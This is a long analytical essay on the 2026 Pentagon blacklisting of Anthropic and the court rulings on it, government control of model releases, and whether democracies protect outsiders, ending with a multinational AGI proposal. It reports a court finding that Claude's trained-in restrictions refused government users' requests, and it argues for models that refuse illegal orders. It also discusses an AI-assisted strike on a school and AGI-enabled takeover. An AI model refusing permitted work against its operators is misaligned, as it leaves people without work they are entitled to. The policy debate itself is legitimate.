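American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. The fullest account of what happened next is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in August.

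In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On 24 February 2026 he met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defence secretary). Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the country couldn't do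 without it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. About an hour later Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed that ban.

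The written justification came one business day after Hegseth's announcement, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

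More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. In September, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters on 4 March, each based on a different law, as the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. The laws differ in whom they cover and where a company can challenge them, so Anthropic had to sue in both San Francisco and Washington.

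| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Warning to the company | None in the statute | Required beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
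| Where to challenge it | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days later. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under Section 3252. It didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

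The D.C. Circuit was less willing to intervene. On 8 April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that the designation stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Anthropic could still work with the rest of the government.

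In August Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without saying so publicly. But Lin found no sign that anyone had raised a supply-chain concern before the argument became public, although the two limits had been in the contract for two years. Hegseth and Trump had acted the day after Amodei's statement and had attacked the company's "arrogance" and politics.

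She also found little support for the security case. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what people ask it to do. Michael had sworn on 17 March that the company might shut Claude down during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. It used one by Michael, who was still negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical notices he sent to committees didn't mention any, and Congress did not ask for more information.

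In September the Pentagon said that the designation stood. This was true of the designation under Section 4713, which Lin had no power to review. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed using Claude in a military operation abroad. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would work when needed.

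On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It also accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear the company's objections later. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

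Judge Karen Henderson dissented, disputing that Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her as telling the lawyers in May that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and that the designation was "a spectacular overreach". She asked Anthropic's lawyer whether there was any evidence that the company was a bad actor. Law & Crime reported that the lawyer seemed surprised by how favorable the question was to his case.

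The two rulings don't formally contradict each other on what a supply-chain risk is, because "any person" covers more people than "an adversary". They do conflict on why the government acted. Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing, because she could point to the timing, the public insults and Michael's friendly email. The majority has a better point about reliability. A commander who discovers during a battle that a model won't do something has a serious problem, whatever the supplier intended. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

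But that is a reason to test the model or buy another one. Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog, points out that the Pentagon didn't wind down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Section 4713 requires a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which looks like a less intrusive measure.

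### The case since October

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the warning Congress required.

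The request was still open in the second half of November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was also unresolved in October. Both sides had agreed to wait for the decision in Washington.

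If the blacklisting was a mistake, the courts corrected the broadest part of it in 27 days. That was much faster than the 22 years it took to deal with COINTELPRO, mainly because the government announced the measures on social media and the victim could afford excellent lawyers. But the narrower designation was still in force more than eight months after Hegseth signed it.

Even this may be slow for AI. Katsas's court took four months to decide after the May hearing, where he said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". He was explaining why the Pentagon had to worry about future models as well as the one it already had.

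### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they can't remove Amodei. If a company could decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, voters would lose control of some military policy. Hegseth made this argument, which has some merit by Popper's test, when he wrote that the commander in chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

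Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He agrees with Lin that the government can't end judicial review just by invoking national security, and that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks the Pentagon can't base its plans on a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

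The government also raised a version of the worry about hidden loyalties when its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly change a future model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". The danger is worth taking seriously, but Lin noted that many other suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed from them in disagreeing publicly. Anyone planning such a change would be unlikely to draw attention to the company by arguing with the secretary in the newspapers. Testing every supplier's models would protect the Pentagon much better than excluding Anthropic.

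Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but she objected to punishing a company across the whole economy for saying no and explaining why. Anthropic's supporters can make the same objection without claiming that companies should run the army. People who refuse orders are one check on power, and that check is much weaker if the government can ruin them. The trade associations of other government contractors told Lin they feared similar treatment, also without warning.

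Anthropic had broad support. Employees of OpenAI and Google, its main competitors, filed a brief for it in Washington. So did 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers and several Catholic theologians. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon, Thayer's.

A supplier's refusal is a much weaker check than a soldier's, though, because a government that wants AI for surveillance needs only one willing supplier. If there are five capable companies and each independently has an even chance of refusing, all five will refuse only about 3% of the time. Punishing one company for refusing lowers those odds further, because the other four can see what happened.

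Anthropic also could not technically enforce its limits or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have found out if officials had secretly broken the terms. Restrictions trained into the model are closer to a soldier's conscience, because they work whether or not anyone outside is watching. The D.C. Circuit's majority found these restrictions the most troubling. If the ruling stands, a supplier that builds in a refusal could give the government legal grounds to exclude it. Training military AI to refuse illegal orders is one of the main proposed defences against an AI-enabled coup, and developers who want to do this would then have a strong commercial reason not to.

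A contract that allows "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. Officials called the bulk collection of phone records lawful until an appeals court ruled otherwise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed Anthropic in court, argues that Congress has left the matter to a company. A statute on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind every supplier and administration, and voters could hold legislators responsible for it. Until Congress passes one, Americans' protection depends partly on a contract that a new chief executive could change.

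Congress had made no decision about these two uses, which is the most uncomfortable part of the episode for both sides. Supporters of the Pentagon want elected officials to decide, but the decision fell to one department. Supporters of Anthropic have to rely on a private firm's judgement because Congress did not act when it should have.

### The government's control over new models

The second dispute was over who may release a powerful model. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's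 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

There are good reasons for a government to have this power. A model that is very good at hacking could do great damage in the months it takes to pass a law or win a court case. A critic of AI companies might well prefer that the decision be made by an official with some democratic authority than by a chief executive with a share price to protect. The interruption to Anthropic's models was also short, at 19 days.

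Outsiders can't judge whether officials use the power well. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration would not disclose how the framework works. Some details of the tests should stay secret because they could help someone misuse a model. But the government could safely publish who makes the decision, what standard a model has to meet and how a company can appeal. Without that information, voters can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was unsafe or because they disliked its maker.

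That suspicion may be unfair to the Commerce Department. But when Anthropic had to withdraw its models, it was in court against another part of the same administration, and the president in charge of both had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Even if the decision was entirely technical, the company and its competitors had reason to wonder whether it was.

A court would also find this kind of action harder to review. Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review, so a company challenging one would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. An informal request gives a judge even less to examine. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, so there was no order to challenge. A company that needs the government's goodwill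 for its next release may also decide not to sue after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

The dispute over the control of releases is the worse sign for error correction. The Pentagon's measures were harsh but public, so Lin could compare Hegseth's reasons with his actions. The control of releases may be milder and wiser, but it rests on a voluntary framework that outsiders can't read. Truman's temporary order about the atomic bomb similarly became a lasting rule without a vote in Congress. A licensing law with published standards and an expiry date would keep most of the benefits of controlling releases.

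### What the same dispute might look like in China

Advocates of a democratic lead can fairly point to how much Anthropic was able to do. It defied the president in public, sued his administration and won in one of the two courts. Its chief executive kept publishing essays about what the government should do. A federal judge wrote that invoking national security doesn't give officials "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

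Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, fared very differently after he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the stock market listing of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, and no Chinese judge was going to order the regulators to explain the decision. Ma then disappeared from public view for about three months.

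The difference between the two systems was still large in 2026, but both governments punished a prominent company soon after its leader had criticised officials. The American advantage was that the company could go to court, and that advantage depends on independent judges and on officials who obey them. A district judge in San Francisco ordered federal agencies to restore Anthropic's access. An administration that had a decisive lead in AI, and needed fewer people to carry out its orders, would find it easier to ignore such a ruling.

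### Measuring the health of American democracy

One company's lawsuit can't show whether American checks are holding in general. Researchers have tried to measure this more systematically, mostly by asking experts. V-Dem, the Swedish project whose March 2026 report described the speed of American decline as unprecedented, has thousands of specialists answer detailed questions about elections, courts, legislatures and the press in countries they know well. A statistical model then adjusts for some specialists being stricter than others. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, covers limits on the executive as well as elections.

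Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists at American universities, uses a simpler method. It asks hundreds of other political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average was 67 after the November 2024 election and 55 in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump returned to office. A 12-point fall in three months is large for a survey like this, but it came before any of the events described here.

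The main criticism of both projects is that they measure experts' opinions. American political scientists are mostly on the left and may judge a Republican president more harshly. Alarming news may also affect their judgements. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng used measures that require less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little evidence that democracy had declined around the world over the previous decade, and suggested that the experts might just have become gloomier.

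This is a good reason not to treat a score of 55 as an objective measurement. But objective measures have the opposite weakness. A leader can take over gradually while elections continue, so a count of election results may miss the damage until late. Neither the blacklisting of Anthropic nor Lin's injunction would appear in such a count. Little and Meng also wrote about the world as a whole, and before Trump's second term, so their results don't settle what has happened in the United States since.

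### The midterm elections

Voters had their first chance to respond on 3 November 2026, a little over eight months after Trump's order against Anthropic. The elections took place on schedule, which is evidence for the advocates. A party that takes even one chamber of Congress from the president's party gains the power to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. It could demand the testing framework, or ask Hegseth which milder measures he considered before he excluded Anthropic, a question the committees that received his notices had failed to ask.

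Changing the law is much harder. Congress could narrow Section 4713 so that an open disagreement over a contract no longer counts as a supply-chain risk, or it could write rules for releasing new models. Both chambers would have to pass the bill, and if the president vetoed it, two thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. The newly elected Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, ten months after the designation. The officials responsible for both disputes answer to the president, whose term runs until January 2029.

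## Whether voters at home protect people abroad

Americans could vote in November 2026 on how their government had behaved, but they are about 4% of the world's population. An American government with a decisive lead in AI would also have power over the other 96%. Elections correct mistakes that voters notice and care about, so the argument for a democratic lead depends heavily on how democracies have treated people who couldn't vote them out.

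### The Bengal famine of 1943

In 1943 Britain was a parliamentary democracy that ruled India, including Bengal, a province of about 60 million people. Bengal had an elected assembly, but most adults couldn't vote for it. Its ministers had no control over shipping, the currency or the war. The British-run government in Delhi controlled them, under Winston Churchill's War Cabinet in London.

Japan conquered Burma in 1942 and cut off its rice exports. British officials feared that Bengal would be next, so they removed rice from coastal districts and took or destroyed tens of thousands of boats, which villagers needed for fishing and carrying crops to market. A cyclone and a plant disease then damaged the winter harvest. Other Indian provinces restricted their grain exports, and war spending pushed up prices until farm labourers and fishermen could no longer afford to eat.

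The War Cabinet controlled the ships that could have brought grain from abroad. In January 1943 Churchill cut sailings to the Indian Ocean by more than half, mainly to protect Britain's own imports. That summer the government in Delhi asked for 500,000 tons of grain. In August the cabinet offered 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, although Leopold Amery, the minister for India, argued for more. At a pound of grain a day, the amount Delhi requested would have fed about three million people for a year, while the cabinet's offer would have fed fewer than one million. The cabinet later approved larger shipments, but deaths were already near their peak by the end of 1943.

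Estimates of the deaths in Bengal range from 800,000 to 3.8 million. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million, and many later historians put the figure between two and three million.

Historians still disagree about how much food Bengal had during the famine. Amartya Sen calculated that there was more rice in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, and concluded that the main problem was that prices had risen faster than wages. Mark Tauger replied that the harvest figures were unreliable and that plant disease had ruined much more of the crop than they showed. Historians argue more angrily about London's role. Madhusree Mukerjee holds that the cabinet had ships and grain but kept them for less urgent purposes, including postwar stocks, and that Churchill's contempt for Indians played a part. Churchill's defenders answer that ships were desperately scarce and that Bengal's own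 ministers handled the crisis badly. They also cite his appeal to President Roosevelt in April 1944 for ships to carry Australian wheat, which Roosevelt turned down.

Even on the more favorable account, the cabinet had to choose between hungry people in Bengal and other claims on its ships, and only British consumers had members of parliament representing them. A free press helped. In August 1943 The Statesman, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of the starving that made headlines around the world and pushed officials to act. A new viceroy, Archibald Wavell, used the army to distribute food from October. But Britain held no general election between 1935 and July 1945, and there is little sign that the famine mattered to the voters who removed Churchill that July. The inquiry declined to blame the government in London.

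The Bengal famine doesn't refute Sen's thesis that democracies prevent famines, because Bengal didn't govern itself. But the thesis offers little reassurance to countries that might come under a democratic hegemon, because they too could lack control over the decisions that matter most to them.

### Jim Crow

Democracies have also denied the vote to people at home. From 1890, under the system known as Jim Crow, southern American states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to keep Black citizens from voting, and laws to segregate them from white people. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Politicians who defended segregation kept winning elections throughout this period.

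Correcting Jim Crow took 75 years, counting from Mississippi's constitution of 1890, which other states imitated, to the Voting Rights Act of 1965, compared with 22 years for COINTELPRO. The FBI concealed COINTELPRO for most of that time, but everybody knew about Jim Crow. It lasted because too many of the people who could vote either supported it or didn't mind it enough.

Black southerners did have some ways to apply pressure. As citizens they could sue in federal courts, and millions moved north, where they could vote. Those in Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the buses for more than a year. Foreign opinion helped too, as the historian Mary Dudziak describes in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000). In 1952 the Justice Department warned the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was supplying material for Communist propaganda. The propaganda worried the US government because it faced a powerful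 rival and wanted the support of newly independent countries in Asia and Africa.

### Foreigners under American surveillance law

American surveillance law still protects foreigners abroad far less than Americans. The long fight over Section 702 has mostly been about Americans whose messages the agencies collect while watching somebody else. An agency can target foreigners abroad without suspecting them of any crime, as long as it expects them to provide foreign intelligence, which can include information about ordinary foreign policy. The government reported nearly 270,000 targets in 2023. Constitutional law gives them little protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't cover an American search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

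Europeans have obtained somewhat better treatment because American companies want their business. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down agreements that let companies send personal data to the United States, partly because American agencies could get at the data too easily. To allow the transfers to resume, President Biden set up a review court in 2022 for foreigners' complaints. It takes complaints only from countries the attorney general has approved, which are mainly European. People in Nigeria or Pakistan have no comparable market to bargain with. The protection also depends on an executive order, so a later president could withdraw it without Congress.

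### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes teachers calling parents to pick up their children after bombs began falling on Tehran. One father picked up his son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the total at 168.

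The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base, in a building that had once belonged to it. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unpublished review. American databases still listed the building as a military site, although satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

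American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that uses AI to combine intelligence and recommend targets. It cut hours of work to minutes and helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that some users had expected Maven to catch outdated records, though it isn't clear why. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten such staff to one, and nobody on the civilian harm teams checked the school before the launch.

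AI alone is not to blame for the deaths. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from old information. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) groups the strike with earlier American attacks on civilians. One such attack, on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, killed at least 42 people. But speed left people less time to question a bad record, and trust in the software may have made them less inclined to.

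Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some. So Palantir corrected part of the problem, although nobody accepted blame for it.

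Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has shown that the school was one of them. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude on the Pentagon's own systems, so it may be unable to tell the families whether Claude helped choose the target.

By 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike on the Minab school, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Egypt Independent reported that investigators gave them to Central Command in April, and quoted an official who said that failures going back years needed further study. That may be true, but in 2021 the Pentagon took less than a month to admit that it had killed ten civilians in Kabul. More than 120 House Democrats asked about Maven's role in March 2026, and lawmakers demanded the findings again in July, according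 to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the election.

On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran for the strike. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile landing beside the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. In late June Trump still said, "I don't think it was us."

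Voters did turn against the war. Trump and his vice president acknowledged that it had probably contributed to their party's midterm defeats, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). But Americans had their own reasons to dislike the war, since Iran was still attacking American forces and had choked off much of the oil trade through the Strait of Hormuz. If the war had gone well, it might not have hurt Trump politically, however many children died in Minab. If robots did the fighting and AI kept the cost low, voters would have even less reason to look closely at who was being killed.

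Iran's rulers treated the families badly too. They shut down the internet, used the dead children in propaganda and, according to several reports, detained people who tried to contact foreign journalists. Most of what outsiders know about the American failures comes from American officials who talked and reporters who could publish what they said. This openness is a real advantage of having a democracy in the lead, though the United States has so far not admitted responsibility to the parents in Minab.

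### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle would give everyone affected by a decision a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem that people can't decide by vote who is entitled to vote, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Choosing voters by whose interests are at stake seems fairer than accepting inherited borders.

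Giving a vote to everyone a decision affects is circular, because who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who votes. Suppose a cabinet considers sending grain to a starving province and decides against it. Someone could argue that the cabinet changed nothing in the province, so its people had no claim to a vote. Goodin avoids this absurd result by counting everyone whom any possible decision might affect, including decisions that never reach the agenda. This leads him to a case for giving almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

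Critics reasonably object that this leaves no usable boundary. A rise in American interest rates hurts people in Argentina who owe dollars, but few people think Argentines should elect the American central bank. A narrower principle would give a vote only to those who must obey a government's laws. That would have covered the people of Bengal and Black southerners, but not the parents in Minab, who never lived under American law. Goodin considered alternatives to a world electorate, such as limiting what states may do to outsiders or making states compensate those they harm.

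This objection is much weaker if one state has a decisive lead. At present the United States can't do whatever it likes to Argentina or China, so it makes sense to treat most foreigners as only slightly affected by most American decisions. But a government that could overpower everybody would put everybody's basic interests at stake, so it would no longer be hard to say who was affected.

### How outsiders put pressure on powerful states

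Foreigners don't get a vote, so they have to rely on other protections. In *Global Governance and Democratic Accountability* (2003), the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished a government's accountability to the people who put it in power from its accountability to the outsiders it affects. A democracy can be highly accountable to its own voters but have very little accountability to outsiders. In later work with Ruth Grant, Keohane described ways to restrain powerful states without a world electorate, four of which matter most here.

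| Source of pressure | How it can work | Effect of a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | They withhold bases, troops or supplies | The leader may no longer need what they provide |
| Markets | Foreign buyers demand better treatment, as the EU did over data | Foreign custom matters less if AI makes the home economy far richer |
| Law | Courts rule against a state, which complies partly so that others will too | Nobody can retaliate if the leader ignores a ruling |
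| Reputation | Rivals and voters at home make abuse embarrassing | Rivals lose their influence, but voters at home may still care |

International law already does little to constrain the United States. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against it for supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Washington rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In September 2026, investigators for the UN's Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on Minab was a war crime. Their report isn't binding, and the State Department dismissed it, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

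Allies and markets have more influence today. Other countries make essential parts of the chip supply chain, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that they could threaten to withhold these parts to gain access to the leading AI. But they would have to make the threat early, because the leader no longer has to bargain once it can make its own chips or take the factories.

The remaining pressure would come from voters who care about strangers, and such voters do exist. British campaigners collected hundreds of thousands of signatures against the slave trade before parliament abolished it in 1807, and few of the people they helped could vote. PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV that George W. Bush began in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives by the government's count, most of them in Africa. But in January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and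 disrupted the programme within days. Patients in Africa could protest, but they couldn't vote against the American politicians responsible.

This still favours a democratic winner. A decisive lead would free an autocracy, as it would a democracy, from the constraints of allies, markets, courts and rivals, and an autocracy's citizens would have few safe ways to object on behalf of foreigners. But under a democratic winner, people abroad would be relying on the sympathy of its voters, which is much less dependable than having a vote of their own.

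### Eight orders of magnitude

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar offer a strong reply to this in their January 2026 note for Forethought. They consider a scenario in which the first project to build AGI gains a decisive lead and becomes a world government in practice. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), whereas going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. They use this to compare gains in moral diversity, the range of values that influence the outcome. They argue that avoiding a dictator matters far more than including everyone, and that demanding a global democracy could backfire if it led the United States to proceed alone.

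This argument has some merit, because a single ruler may be cruel or mad, while a hundred million people will disagree about most things and hold many of the moral views found in the rest of humanity. Each additional million people probably adds fewer new ideas than the last. The practical point is also hard to dismiss, since no American government is likely to let the rest of the world outvote it.

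But the result depends on counting in factors of ten. In headcount, going from one ruler to a hundred million people adds a hundred million, and going from there to everyone adds another 7.9 billion. Bengal and Jim Crow show how small a large exclusion can look on a logarithmic scale. Britain had about 33 million voters in 1945, while its Indian empire had roughly 390 million people. Going from one ruler to the British electorate is a gain of 7.5 orders of magnitude, and including every Indian adds only 1.1 more. By this measure, Britain was nearly nine tenths of the way to including everybody when the Bengal famine began. In the United States under Jim Crow, about 10 million of the 132 million people in 1940 were Black southerners, and including them adds only 0.03 of an order of magnitude.

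Moral diversity among voters also doesn't protect people whom those voters all share a reason to neglect. British voters disagreed about socialism, religion and the empire itself, but they had a common interest in imported food because they all ate it.

The benefit of replacing a dictator with a coalition of democracies depends on how the coalition treats outsiders as well as on how many voters it has. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dictator would seriously harm 10% of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 million. A coalition with 800 million citizens would harm 1% of its own people. If it also harmed 2% of outsiders, 152 million people would suffer, so replacing the dictator would achieve most of the possible improvement. If the same coalition harmed 8% of outsiders, the total would be 584 million. Including everyone in the coalition, at the 1% rate, would then spare another 504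 million people, more than twice the 216 million spared by replacing the dictator.

MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that a global electorate might choose authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31%. This is a fair reason to hesitate before giving a simple world majority control of superintelligence. But approving of a strong leader in a survey isn't the same as voting to abolish elections, and even 31% is worrying in the countries that would be in charge. We also can't tell from the survey how either group would treat foreigners, since voters who are devoted to their own democracy may still be indifferent to a famine overseas.

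The two researchers want countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible reassurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Such promises are easiest to believe while those countries can still do something about a breach. Once the project had a decisive lead, voters at home would have to care enough to make it keep its promises.

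## A proposal for AGI governed by several democracies

Allies might keep some control over a democratic winner if they owned part of its project before it won. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed plan for this. The United States and eight other democracies would build AGI together in an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States began with a majority of the votes in that consortium and gave up its majority nine years later.

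### How America lost its majority in Intelsat

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union led the space race, but America was ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory that would also win over poorer countries. The telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite system, which officials expected to serve mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress instead set up a company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements just two years later. The Intelsat network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

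Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which the members first estimated from telephone traffic. America had about 60%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points on top of America's votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, launches and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

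The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger position when the members negotiated a permanent treaty.

That treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in 1973 and capped any member's votes at 40%. Substantive decisions by the board, which had 20 or more governors, needed either two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. America, with 40% of the votes, could still block a proposal under the two-thirds rule, but the other governors could overrule it unless at least three of them took its side.

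By 1996 COMSAT's investment share in Intelsat had fallen to 19%, and the organisation had 139 member countries, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Some owners thought Intelsat made decisions too slowly to keep up with new technology, and the members privatised it in 2001.

American dominance of Intelsat therefore declined a great deal, and peacefully. But part of the decline was automatic, because each country's share depended on how much it used the system, and other countries' use grew. Losing a vote at Intelsat also couldn't endanger the American government, whose armed forces had their own satellites.

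### The design for AGI

The founders would be the five countries that share intelligence as the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members.

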